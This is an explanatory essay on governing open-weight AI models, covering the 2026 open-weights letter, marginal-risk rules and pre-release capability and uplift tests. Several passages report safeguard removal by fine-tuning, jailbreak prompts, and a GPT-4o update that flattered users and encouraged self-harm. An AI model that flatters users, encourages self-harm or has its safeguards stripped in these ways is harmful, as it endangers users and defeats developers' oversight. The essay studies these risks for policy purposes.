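# Governing open-weight AI models by testing and harm-based rules instead of broad bans

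## Open weights and the proposal to test rather than ban

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of most of the best-known AI systems instead keep the models on their own computers and sell access to them. The United States government has considered whether open-weight models need their own rules since at least 2023. The question became urgent in July 2026 because officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. In response, a group of technology companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published by Nvidia (2026). The letter argues that prohibition is the wrong response to the risks, and that openness allows for benchmarking (scoring models on fixed sets of tasks), red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or cause harm) and protections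 tied to demonstrated harms. Whether these measures are adequate depends largely on what changes when a model's weights are published.

### Weights, closed models and open source

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples until the outputs come close to the developer's objective, so no engineer writes them directly. The values of the weights determine how the model behaves, according to a report that a 2023 executive order required from NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department. So anyone who has the weights file and the code to run it has the model. These files can be large. Kimi K3, a Chinese model discussed below, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026) gives the download size as 1.56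 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a post on his programming blog.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Users reach it through a website or an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another) and get back text or images, but not the weights. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as familiar examples. A developer can also take a middle course by sharing the weights only with vetted researchers, or by staging the release so that wider and wider groups get access. A staged release gives problems time to surface at each step, and the developer can stop before the weights are public.

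Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, holds that an open-source AI system must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Its developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight developers supply the parameters but withhold the training data and training code. Some also restrict use. Willison reports that under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above 20 million dollars in any twelve months needs a separate agreement with the developer, Moonshot AI, before any commercial use. Moonshot accurately calls the model "open weight" rather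 than "open source".

This distinction matters because the signatories of the July letter rely heavily on the history of open-source software to argue for openness. An engineer who has a program's source code can read it, find the faulty line and correct it, but no one can yet read a file of 2.8 trillion numbers that way. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that outsiders can investigate and improve such a model far less than they can open-source software. Outsiders can run the model, probe it and measure its outputs, so transparency depends much more on testing for open-weight models than for software.

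They can also fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small and carefully chosen set of examples, which changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour. NTIA notes that this and similar kinds of customisation take far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. A university can fine-tune a model on a language that the developer neglected, and someone else can fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

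### What publication changes

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, see how people use it, or stop them from modifying it.

A developer can withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone, since all users relied on the copy on its servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, only published a better version and asked people to switch. Taking the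 file off the site would not remove the copies already on other people's disks, and some developers never depended on a site. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that by design no single party controls.

Legal orders are a little easier to enforce against large models. A small model runs on a laptop, but very few people own the hardware for a model like Kimi K3, and NTIA observes that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal order is more effective. On the day Moonshot published the K3 weights, Willison counted seven companies offering the model through a single marketplace. A court could identify those companies but not everyone who holds a copy, and a host in another country may ignore its orders.

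Developers lose sight of how people use open-weight models because the models run on users' own machines. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse in their requests and close their accounts. It can also run filters, separate programs that inspect what goes in and what comes out. With an open-weight model, the user decides whether to run any such checks. Casper and colleagues add that researchers also find it hard to establish who uses open-weight models and for what, which makes any assessment of their harms and benefits less certain. The difference between open and closed models is one of degree. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that providers of closed models also see little of what their customers do with the output.

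Free modification worries safety researchers most. Further training can remove a safeguard inside the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. One skilled person can do this, and everyone else can download the result. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training.

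Closed models have these problems too. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse. Several developers also sell fine-tuning through their APIs, and researchers have used it to remove safeguards from closed models. But the developer of a closed model can notice misuse and respond. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the very largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

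### What openness gives in return

Open weights give users the control that developers lose. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending its records to an outside company, and no supplier can raise the price or retire the version it depends on. Pierre Stock, a vice president at Mistral, told CNN that firms in regulated industries such as finance are especially keen on open models for reasons like these, and that they use them to build their own cyber defences, among other things.

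Cost is the other big attraction. Users pay for computation but not for the weights, at least where the licence allows, and CNN describes the popular open models as much cheaper than the American closed ones and only months behind them in capability. On K3's first day, most rival hosts charged exactly what Moonshot charged, so competition among hosts does not cut prices immediately. Researchers need weights for work that no API permits, such as interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, independent safety researchers could study a near-frontier model without asking permission. Startups can build on a strong model without paying to train one, which allows more than a few firms to compete. Tse and colleagues set out these benefits at length and also take the risks seriously. Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework with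 the safety organisation Concordia AI, develops open models itself.

### The letter of 24 July 2026

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than its American rivals. Within days, people in Washington were discussing restrictions, some of which had been considered before. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered in 2025 putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who worried about harming innovation blocked those plans, but some of those officials had since left.

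Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such cases. In the same week, the administration defended open-weight models in general.

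The letter came out on 24 July, three days before Moonshot released the K3 weights for download. Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) notes that the signatories mention neither China nor Moonshot. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the copy of the letter that continued to collect names, had more than 270 by 3 August. Many signatories stand to gain. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia profits from every additional model that needs chips, while companies that depend on selling access to closed models have the opposite incentive. Because both sides have commercial interests, those interests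 are a poor guide to which side is right.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the original developer cannot control the weights after release, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. These facts are not in dispute, but the signatories reject prohibition as the remedy. They argue that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

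The signatories describe their alternative in one sentence. They write that openness lets people benchmark models rigorously, red team them and adopt "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas critics merely assume that closed systems are safer. This is a claim about what openness makes possible, not yet a policy. In the next paragraph, they ask policymakers for computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and no "premature restrictions". Only the evaluation frameworks concern testing, and the signatories ask the government to invest in them without proposing that developers be required to pass any evaluation.

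The signatories name the instruments they want but give little detail about them. They do not say who should run the tests, what result would be too dangerous, or what should happen to a model that reaches it. They also do not say whether testing should come before or after publication, which matters because nobody can take back a release. "Demonstrated" could mean that someone has suffered an injury, or that a test has shown the ability to cause one. It would be unfair to expect a testing protocol in a letter that hundreds of companies can sign, but someone has to settle these details before anyone can tell whether the proposal would work.

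### Anthropic's reply

The most prominent company missing from the list was Anthropic, the developer of the closed model Claude. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thinks open weights potentially carry more risk than closed ones, for the reasons already given. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not affect the people he worries about, because those planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

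Amodei instead wants tighter controls on advanced chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testers would check models before release for cyber and biological risks and for alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He says the testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective, and he thinks this may be possible. In the body of the post, he doesn't specify how capable a model must be to require testing or what would happen if it failed.

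He agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but disputes their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. But "necessarily" is his word. The signatories write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, so the written positions are closer than the dispute suggested. Both sides want testing, but they disagree about whether a developer may decline it.

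Not everyone accepted Amodei's denial. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. In summarizing his position, Amodei rules out a ban on open-weight models "as a category", so his denial and the report could both be true.

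### Four positions

Much of the July dispute consisted of people attacking a ban that their opponents denied wanting. It helps to distinguish four positions.

Under *no special rules*, open-weight models fall under the same general law as other software, and developers don't have to test them before release. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, comes close to this position. He describes the pressure for restrictions as an attempt by the leading closed laboratories to have the government eliminate their open-source competition. American policy has moved in the same direction, at least for now. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August the White House told companies it would leave open-weight models out of even its voluntary testing programme.

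*Voluntary testing with harm-based rules* is the most natural reading of the July letter as policy. Developers test by choice or because their industry expects it, and legal rules apply where evidence shows a harm. Supporters of this approach can still be demanding. Tse and colleagues, for example, propose a non-binding framework in which developers would set warning levels more conservatively for open-weight models than for closed ones, because so few controls still work once the weights are published.

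Amodei supports mandatory testing, under which the law would require the developer of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to submit it to tests before release. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article on the national security law site Just Security, adds a consequence that Amodei leaves out, suggesting that access to the American market could depend on passing. Under such a rule, a government might well keep a particular model out, but only after that model had failed the tests.

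*Broad restriction* bars the release or use of a whole class of models, such as all open-weight models above some level of capability or all those from one country, regardless of how each one performed in tests. In July, officials reportedly discussed restrictions based on country: sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Such measures would not apply to an equally capable American open-weight model. By the end of the month, the White House was said to favour bans on specific Chinese models. If officials chose those models by their test results, the policy would be close to mandatory testing. If they chose them by nationality, it would still be a broad restriction, though it would cover fewer models.

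## Marginal risk as the measure of a release

The usual measure for deciding whether a developer should publish a model is marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA judged open weights this way in its 2024 report. Estimating marginal risk requires comparing a model's test scores with what is already available. Suppose a new open-weight model correctly answers 60% of a set of questions about handling dangerous viruses. Publishing it adds little risk if last year's open models score the same or the answers are easy to find online, but it may add a great deal if nothing else available comes close. The measure works well for a single release, but the result depends heavily on the chosen comparison, and a rule based only on what each release adds can let total risk grow without limit.

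### Six steps, applied to altered intimate images

The best-known method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products.) The group of 25 included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models. The paper adapts threat modelling, a practice from computer security, into six steps. One of its examples is sexual images digitally altered without the subject's consent.

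1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, who would do it and with what resources. Here it is individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, altering pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. People had used Photoshop for this for years, and a Telegram bot running older techniques had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
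3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across them. The software was harder to control because it ran on ordinary devices and had already spread widely.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given the previous two answers. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict one particular person, and once somebody shares that version, people without any expertise can use it far more easily than Photoshop. A closed developer can block such requests, while users of an open model easily get round the block. There had also been several real incidents with identifiable victims.
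5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Cracking down on versions tailored for this abuse, and on the images themselves, is more feasible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Better safeguards in future models would do nothing about the models already published, and abusers could move to small or encrypted platforms.

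Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose considerable marginal risk in this case, but little in automated searches for software flaws. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models for such searches. Attackers already had good tools, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. The sixth step is important here because the finding depended on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now needs checking again, because AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that in April 2026 two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. A finding of low marginal risk applies to a particular model at a particular time.

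The steps also expose gaps in arguments about danger. Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. Some researchers, for example, had shown that language models give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. But it can't show on its own whether open models have increased the risk. Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

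Even a complete analysis would not be enough for a developer to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding it. The method also covers only threats that somebody has thought of.

### Putting numbers on the added harm

The comparison can be written as a simple formula:

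added expected harm = number of attempts × rise in the probability of success × harm per success

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack ten times a year, each success costs its victims 100 million dollars, and a new model raises the chance of success from 5% to 7%. The added expected harm is 10 × 0.02 × 100 million, or 20 million dollars a year.

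The rise has to be measured in percentage points, not relative to where it started. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with heart attacks and shark attacks. If deaths from each rose by 5%, the rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse, because heart attacks kill so many more people. In the invented example, a model that tripled the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% would add 2 million dollars a year in expected harm, while one that raised it from 50% to 55%, a relative increase of only 10%, would add 50 million.

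The formula also assumes that the release changes only the chance of success. If more people try because attacks are easier, and attempts rise from ten to fifteen a year, expected harm goes from $50 million (10 × 0.05 × $100 million) to $105 million (15 × 0.07 × $100 million). The release then adds $55 million in expected harm, instead of the $20 million it would add if attempts stayed at ten. Altered intimate images are largely a problem of increased attempts. Skilled Photoshop users could always make them, but open models greatly increased the number of people who could try.

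Researchers have begun to estimate such quantities for real threats. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimates how much their use adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same approach to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses. Cybercrime is common enough to provide some statistics, but biological attacks that kill thousands are not. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives this lack of data as one reason to prefer marginal risk. Researchers can't say with confidence how likely a rare catastrophe is, but they may still be able to tell whether one model would help an attacker more than another.

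### Other open models, closed models or no AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they mean when they refer to marginal risk. The paper distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Open-weight releases complicate the comparison further because the most capable existing models are usually closed and have safeguards.

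Suppose that an attacker using a new open-weight model would succeed 18% of the time. With the same invented numbers for everything else, the added risk could be large or nothing at all:

| Compared with | Attacker's success rate | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 13 points |
| The best existing open-weight model | 12% | 6 points |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards working | 9% | 9 points |
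| The best closed model, with its safeguards bypassed | 20% | none |

To judge what publication would change now, evaluators should compare the new model with the best help the attacker can actually get. This is the existing open model, at 12%, unless the attacker can get round the closed model's safeguards, in which case the new model adds nothing. The comparison with closed models therefore depends on how well their safeguards work, which someone has to measure. Kapoor and colleagues insist on this measurement because people who compare an open release with a closed one often assume the closed one is safe.

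The opposite mistake is to compare the two models' raw abilities and ignore their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. An open model that trails closed ones would nearly always pass a test of raw ability, even if it gave many people an ability that only a company's vetted customers had before. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before the same cyber capabilities become available without the safeguards. An open release ends that preparation time even if it only matches the closed models.

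Tse and colleagues compare open models with the most capable closed models mainly to decide how much scrutiny a release should get. An open model that exceeds that level would receive the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. This seems a reasonable use of the comparison, but a model below that level may still be unsafe to publish.

### How small additions accumulate

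Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 3 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, compared with the models already available. Without AI, the chance is 5%. The first developer's model raises it by 2 points to 7%, so the release passes. The second developer's model raises it to 9%, which is 4 points above the original level but only 2 above the level with existing models, so it also passes. After ten such releases, the chance of success is 25%, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. At ten attempts a year and 100 million dollars of harm per success, expected harm has risen from 50 million dollars a year to 250 million.

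The measurements are accurate, with ten releases adding 2 points each for a total of 20, but the rule limits only the size of each addition and not the number of additions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the general problem: successive increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk, even if the addition from each release appears acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the boiling frog, which supposedly doesn't notice the water getting hotter, and suggests that total risk could rise in this way without anyone detecting it.

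Open weights make accumulated risk harder to undo. If a company withdraws a closed model, attackers may lose the best help available to them, and later models are then compared against a lower baseline. Published weights stay in circulation, so the baseline set by open models can only rise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) therefore rejects judging an open release only against earlier open releases, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

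Developers could also exploit the rule deliberately. The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company whose next model would add too much risk can release several intermediate models, each permitted, and reach the same level. Risk also builds up faster with more developers, since ten companies that each add 1% in a month add 10% between them.

### The advantage of going second

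The same rule treats identical models differently depending on when they appear. Suppose a careful developer withholds a model because it would raise the chance of success from 5% to 9%, an increase of 4 points. Then a foreign company not bound by the rule publishes an equally capable model. The existing level is now 9%, so the careful developer's model adds nothing and can be released. An American company could cite Kimi K3 today to justify publishing an equally capable model. CFG's *can open weight models ever be safe*, an article from a European think tank, criticizes DeepSeek and Alibaba for publishing models within weeks of a tested release of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

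Some companies have written this comparison into their policies. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, indicated that they considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. The conditions included not meaningfully increasing overall risk and keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's. That last condition would slow a race to the bottom but not prevent one, because the least careful company would still determine how far the others could relax their safeguards.

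Williams and colleagues also doubt that the second release is as harmless as it looks. Misuse stays at the same level only if attackers already know about the first dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They question the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. A well-known company's model might reach people who had never heard of the earlier one. Risks that don't involve an attacker, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, whatever other models exist. These objections are strongest when the first model is obscure or difficult to run. A second model probably changes little if the first is popular and every cloud company offers it.

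Other industries use relative standards without this decline. Under a European transport regulation principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A new railway therefore has to match good existing railways, whereas a new AI model only has to be not much worse than the most dangerous model already available.

### Fixed baselines, ceilings and budgets

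The simplest remedy is to compare every release with the same baseline, such as the world without AI or the technology of a particular year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes static historical standards like these as one of the two approaches developers take. If the baseline in the example stayed at 5%, only the first of the ten releases would pass under the 3-point limit, so the limit would have to change too. A limit of 15 points above the fixed baseline would be equivalent to a ceiling of 20%. Seven releases would pass, bringing the chance of success to 19%, and the eighth would fail because it would raise that chance to 21%.

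An absolute capability threshold limits the ability of the model itself, so nothing a competitor publishes can change it. Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for open-weight models well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway there, because the safeguards are so unreliable and nobody can recall the model. They would not treat every detectable improvement as intolerable, partly because that would punish developers for testing carefully. However, capability is only a rough proxy for risk. A model may do well on a virology exam and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory, and a threshold set at a particular score would not distinguish exam performance from practical usefulness.

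A third possibility is a cumulative budget, in which all developers together may add only so much risk over a given period. The LessWrong post mentions a similar idea, a permitted rate of increase, though its author has not seen anyone propose one. If the budget were 10 points a year, five of the releases in the example could go ahead and the sixth would have to wait. This limits accumulation more directly than a limit on each release, and it removes the benefit of splitting one large step into several small ones. But someone would have to decide who gets to use the budget. First come, first served would encourage companies to hurry, which a safety rule should discourage. The budget would also need an authority that could measure and count releases everywhere, including those of foreign developers who had never agreed to take part. And if the budget renewed every year, total risk could still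 grow without limit.

### When an absolute standard changes nothing

Defenders of open models object that a risk ceiling can forbid a release without making anyone safer. Suppose the ceiling is a 20% chance of success for attackers, and a foreign company has already published a model that gives them 25%. If a domestic developer then builds an equally risky model, the rule blocks its release. Attackers keep using the foreign model, while hospitals, researchers and startups lose the benefits of the new one. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It also calls for regulators to weigh benefits against proven risks and to require a minimum level of confidence in the evidence.

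Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that when OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other models on a biology test in August 2025, the best models, both open and closed, were already within five percentage points of its estimate of expert performance. A threshold set halfway to expert level on that test would have come too late to keep the capability from becoming available.

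The objection is right about models that add nothing, but it doesn't justify the 3-point rule, under which every release added something. A regulator could combine the two standards by letting a release add a little risk as long as the total stays below the ceiling, and otherwise allowing it only if it adds nothing to what attackers can already get. In the example, the eighth release would still fail because it would raise the chance of success from 19% to 21%, while a second model at 19% would pass. If a foreign model raised the level to 25%, domestic developers could match it but not exceed it. Developers who release second would still have some advantage, and Williams and colleagues' doubts about whether a second model is harmless would still apply. But the combined standard would at least stop the companies it covers from raising the total above the ceiling themselves.

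Such a rule would depend on showing that a model adds no risk, which is hard. Raman and colleagues recommend more testing with a larger sample whenever the range of uncertainty around a result includes the threshold, but detecting a small difference takes a very large sample. By the standard statistical formula, an experiment would need about 2,200 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 5% to 7%. Regulators are unlikely to run an experiment that large for every release. Testers can compare models' scores on a fixed set of questions much more cheaply, but they then have to show how a difference in scores affects an attacker's chance of success.

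## Benchmarks and other capability tests before release

A capability test gives a model tasks related to a dangerous activity and scores the results. It is hard to infer from the score what an attacker could do with the model. Zhang lists three main methods: automated tests, red teaming by experts, and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Most of the public evidence about particular open-weight models comes from automated tests because, unlike uplift trials, they are cheap enough to run on every new release.

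### One test from start to finish

On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the British government's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint evaluation of how well the model could attack a computer network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

Testers begin by defining a threat, in this case an attacker who already has access to a company's network and wants the model to carry out the rest of the attack. Zhang complains that evaluators often describe the attacker vaguely, and proposes that they state six things in advance: the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that doesn't help a state intelligence agency may greatly help a small criminal group, so a score means little unless testers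 specify the attacker.

Testers then need tasks that stand in for the threat, since they can't attack a real company. They used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance. The testers gave K3 ten runs, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). They ran the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off so that a refusal would not be mistaken for inability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

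K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, reached step 11. The most capable closed American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

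By the standard exact calculation, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. That one success still matters more than the average of 17 steps, because attackers can try again. If the true rate were 10%, they would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The simulation had no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network the early failures might alert somebody.

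The last step is to compare the score with a capability threshold, a level that triggers a stated precaution. According to Zhang, the safety policies of the leading developers work as nested if-then commitments. A company might restrict access to verified users if a model crosses a lower threshold, and not release it publicly if it crosses a higher one. Nearly all of these policies have thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. UK AISI and CAISI reported what K3 could do but set no threshold for it, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

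### From question sets to simulated networks

Capability tests range from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic, and question sets are the cheapest. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of multiple-choice science questions that experts answer correctly and most other people get wrong. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models outperform PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry at answering open-ended questions and even at troubleshooting laboratory work. But a high score doesn't show that a model is useful in practice, partly because experts write the questions, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

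In agent tasks, the model gets tools and works through several steps towards a goal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, and 19 suit people with three to ten. Only eight require an expert with more than ten years' experience, so the level that matters most is tested with the fewest tasks.

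ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a harder set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then has to build the most powerful attack it can, earning partial credit for each milestone. K3 scored 32% through partial credit but never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The benchmark does not test whether a model can find the flaws itself.

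Simulated networks test whether a model can keep following a long plan, which short tasks cannot measure. However, "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive software, and its designers built in a path for the attacker. When a model stalls partway, AISI can't tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacked the security skill for that step or lost track of the long task.

More realistic tests also give less precise results. Writing 70 short tasks is much easier than building 70 networks, so AISI treats comparisons based on its few networks as weaker evidence than those based on its short tasks. The problem is worse in experiments with people.

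### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift study measures how much better people do with a model than without it, which is what we need to know to assess marginal risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific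 instruction. Participants attempted five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy rather than a dangerous one. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without the models (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Relative to the internet group's 6.6%, the models might have lowered success to about 1.6%, a fall of 5 percentage points, or raised it to about 17%, a rise of nearly 11. A regulator whose rule allowed a rise of at most 3 points could not have determined whether these models passed.

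The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the models had doubled the odds of success.

To get more out of the data, the researchers later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the evidence across tasks while allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. It estimates that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that if the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies in that range. The range includes a reduction of about a quarter, no effect, and a doubling. A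 tripling is unlikely, so the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect. It is poor evidence that there is no effect, because the Bayesian model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one they had registered in advance.

Other results point to a modest benefit. Of the people with language models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. The first group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models often made mistakes on the task that required analysing genetic sequences.

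The trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. They had only four hours of training in using language models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

The trial used closed models, but with their filters off they resembled what an open-weight release gives everybody. Open models have since caught up with them, at least in general ability. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, while GPT-5, the highest-scoring model available to participants, scores 150.0. The difference is well within the margin of error, and a general index is weak evidence of ability in biology. But the trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February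 2026, so evidence of this kind arrives when the models tested are already old.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A quicker way to judge an open-weight model is to check when closed models first matched its performance. The lag roughly indicates how long defenders have had to prepare.

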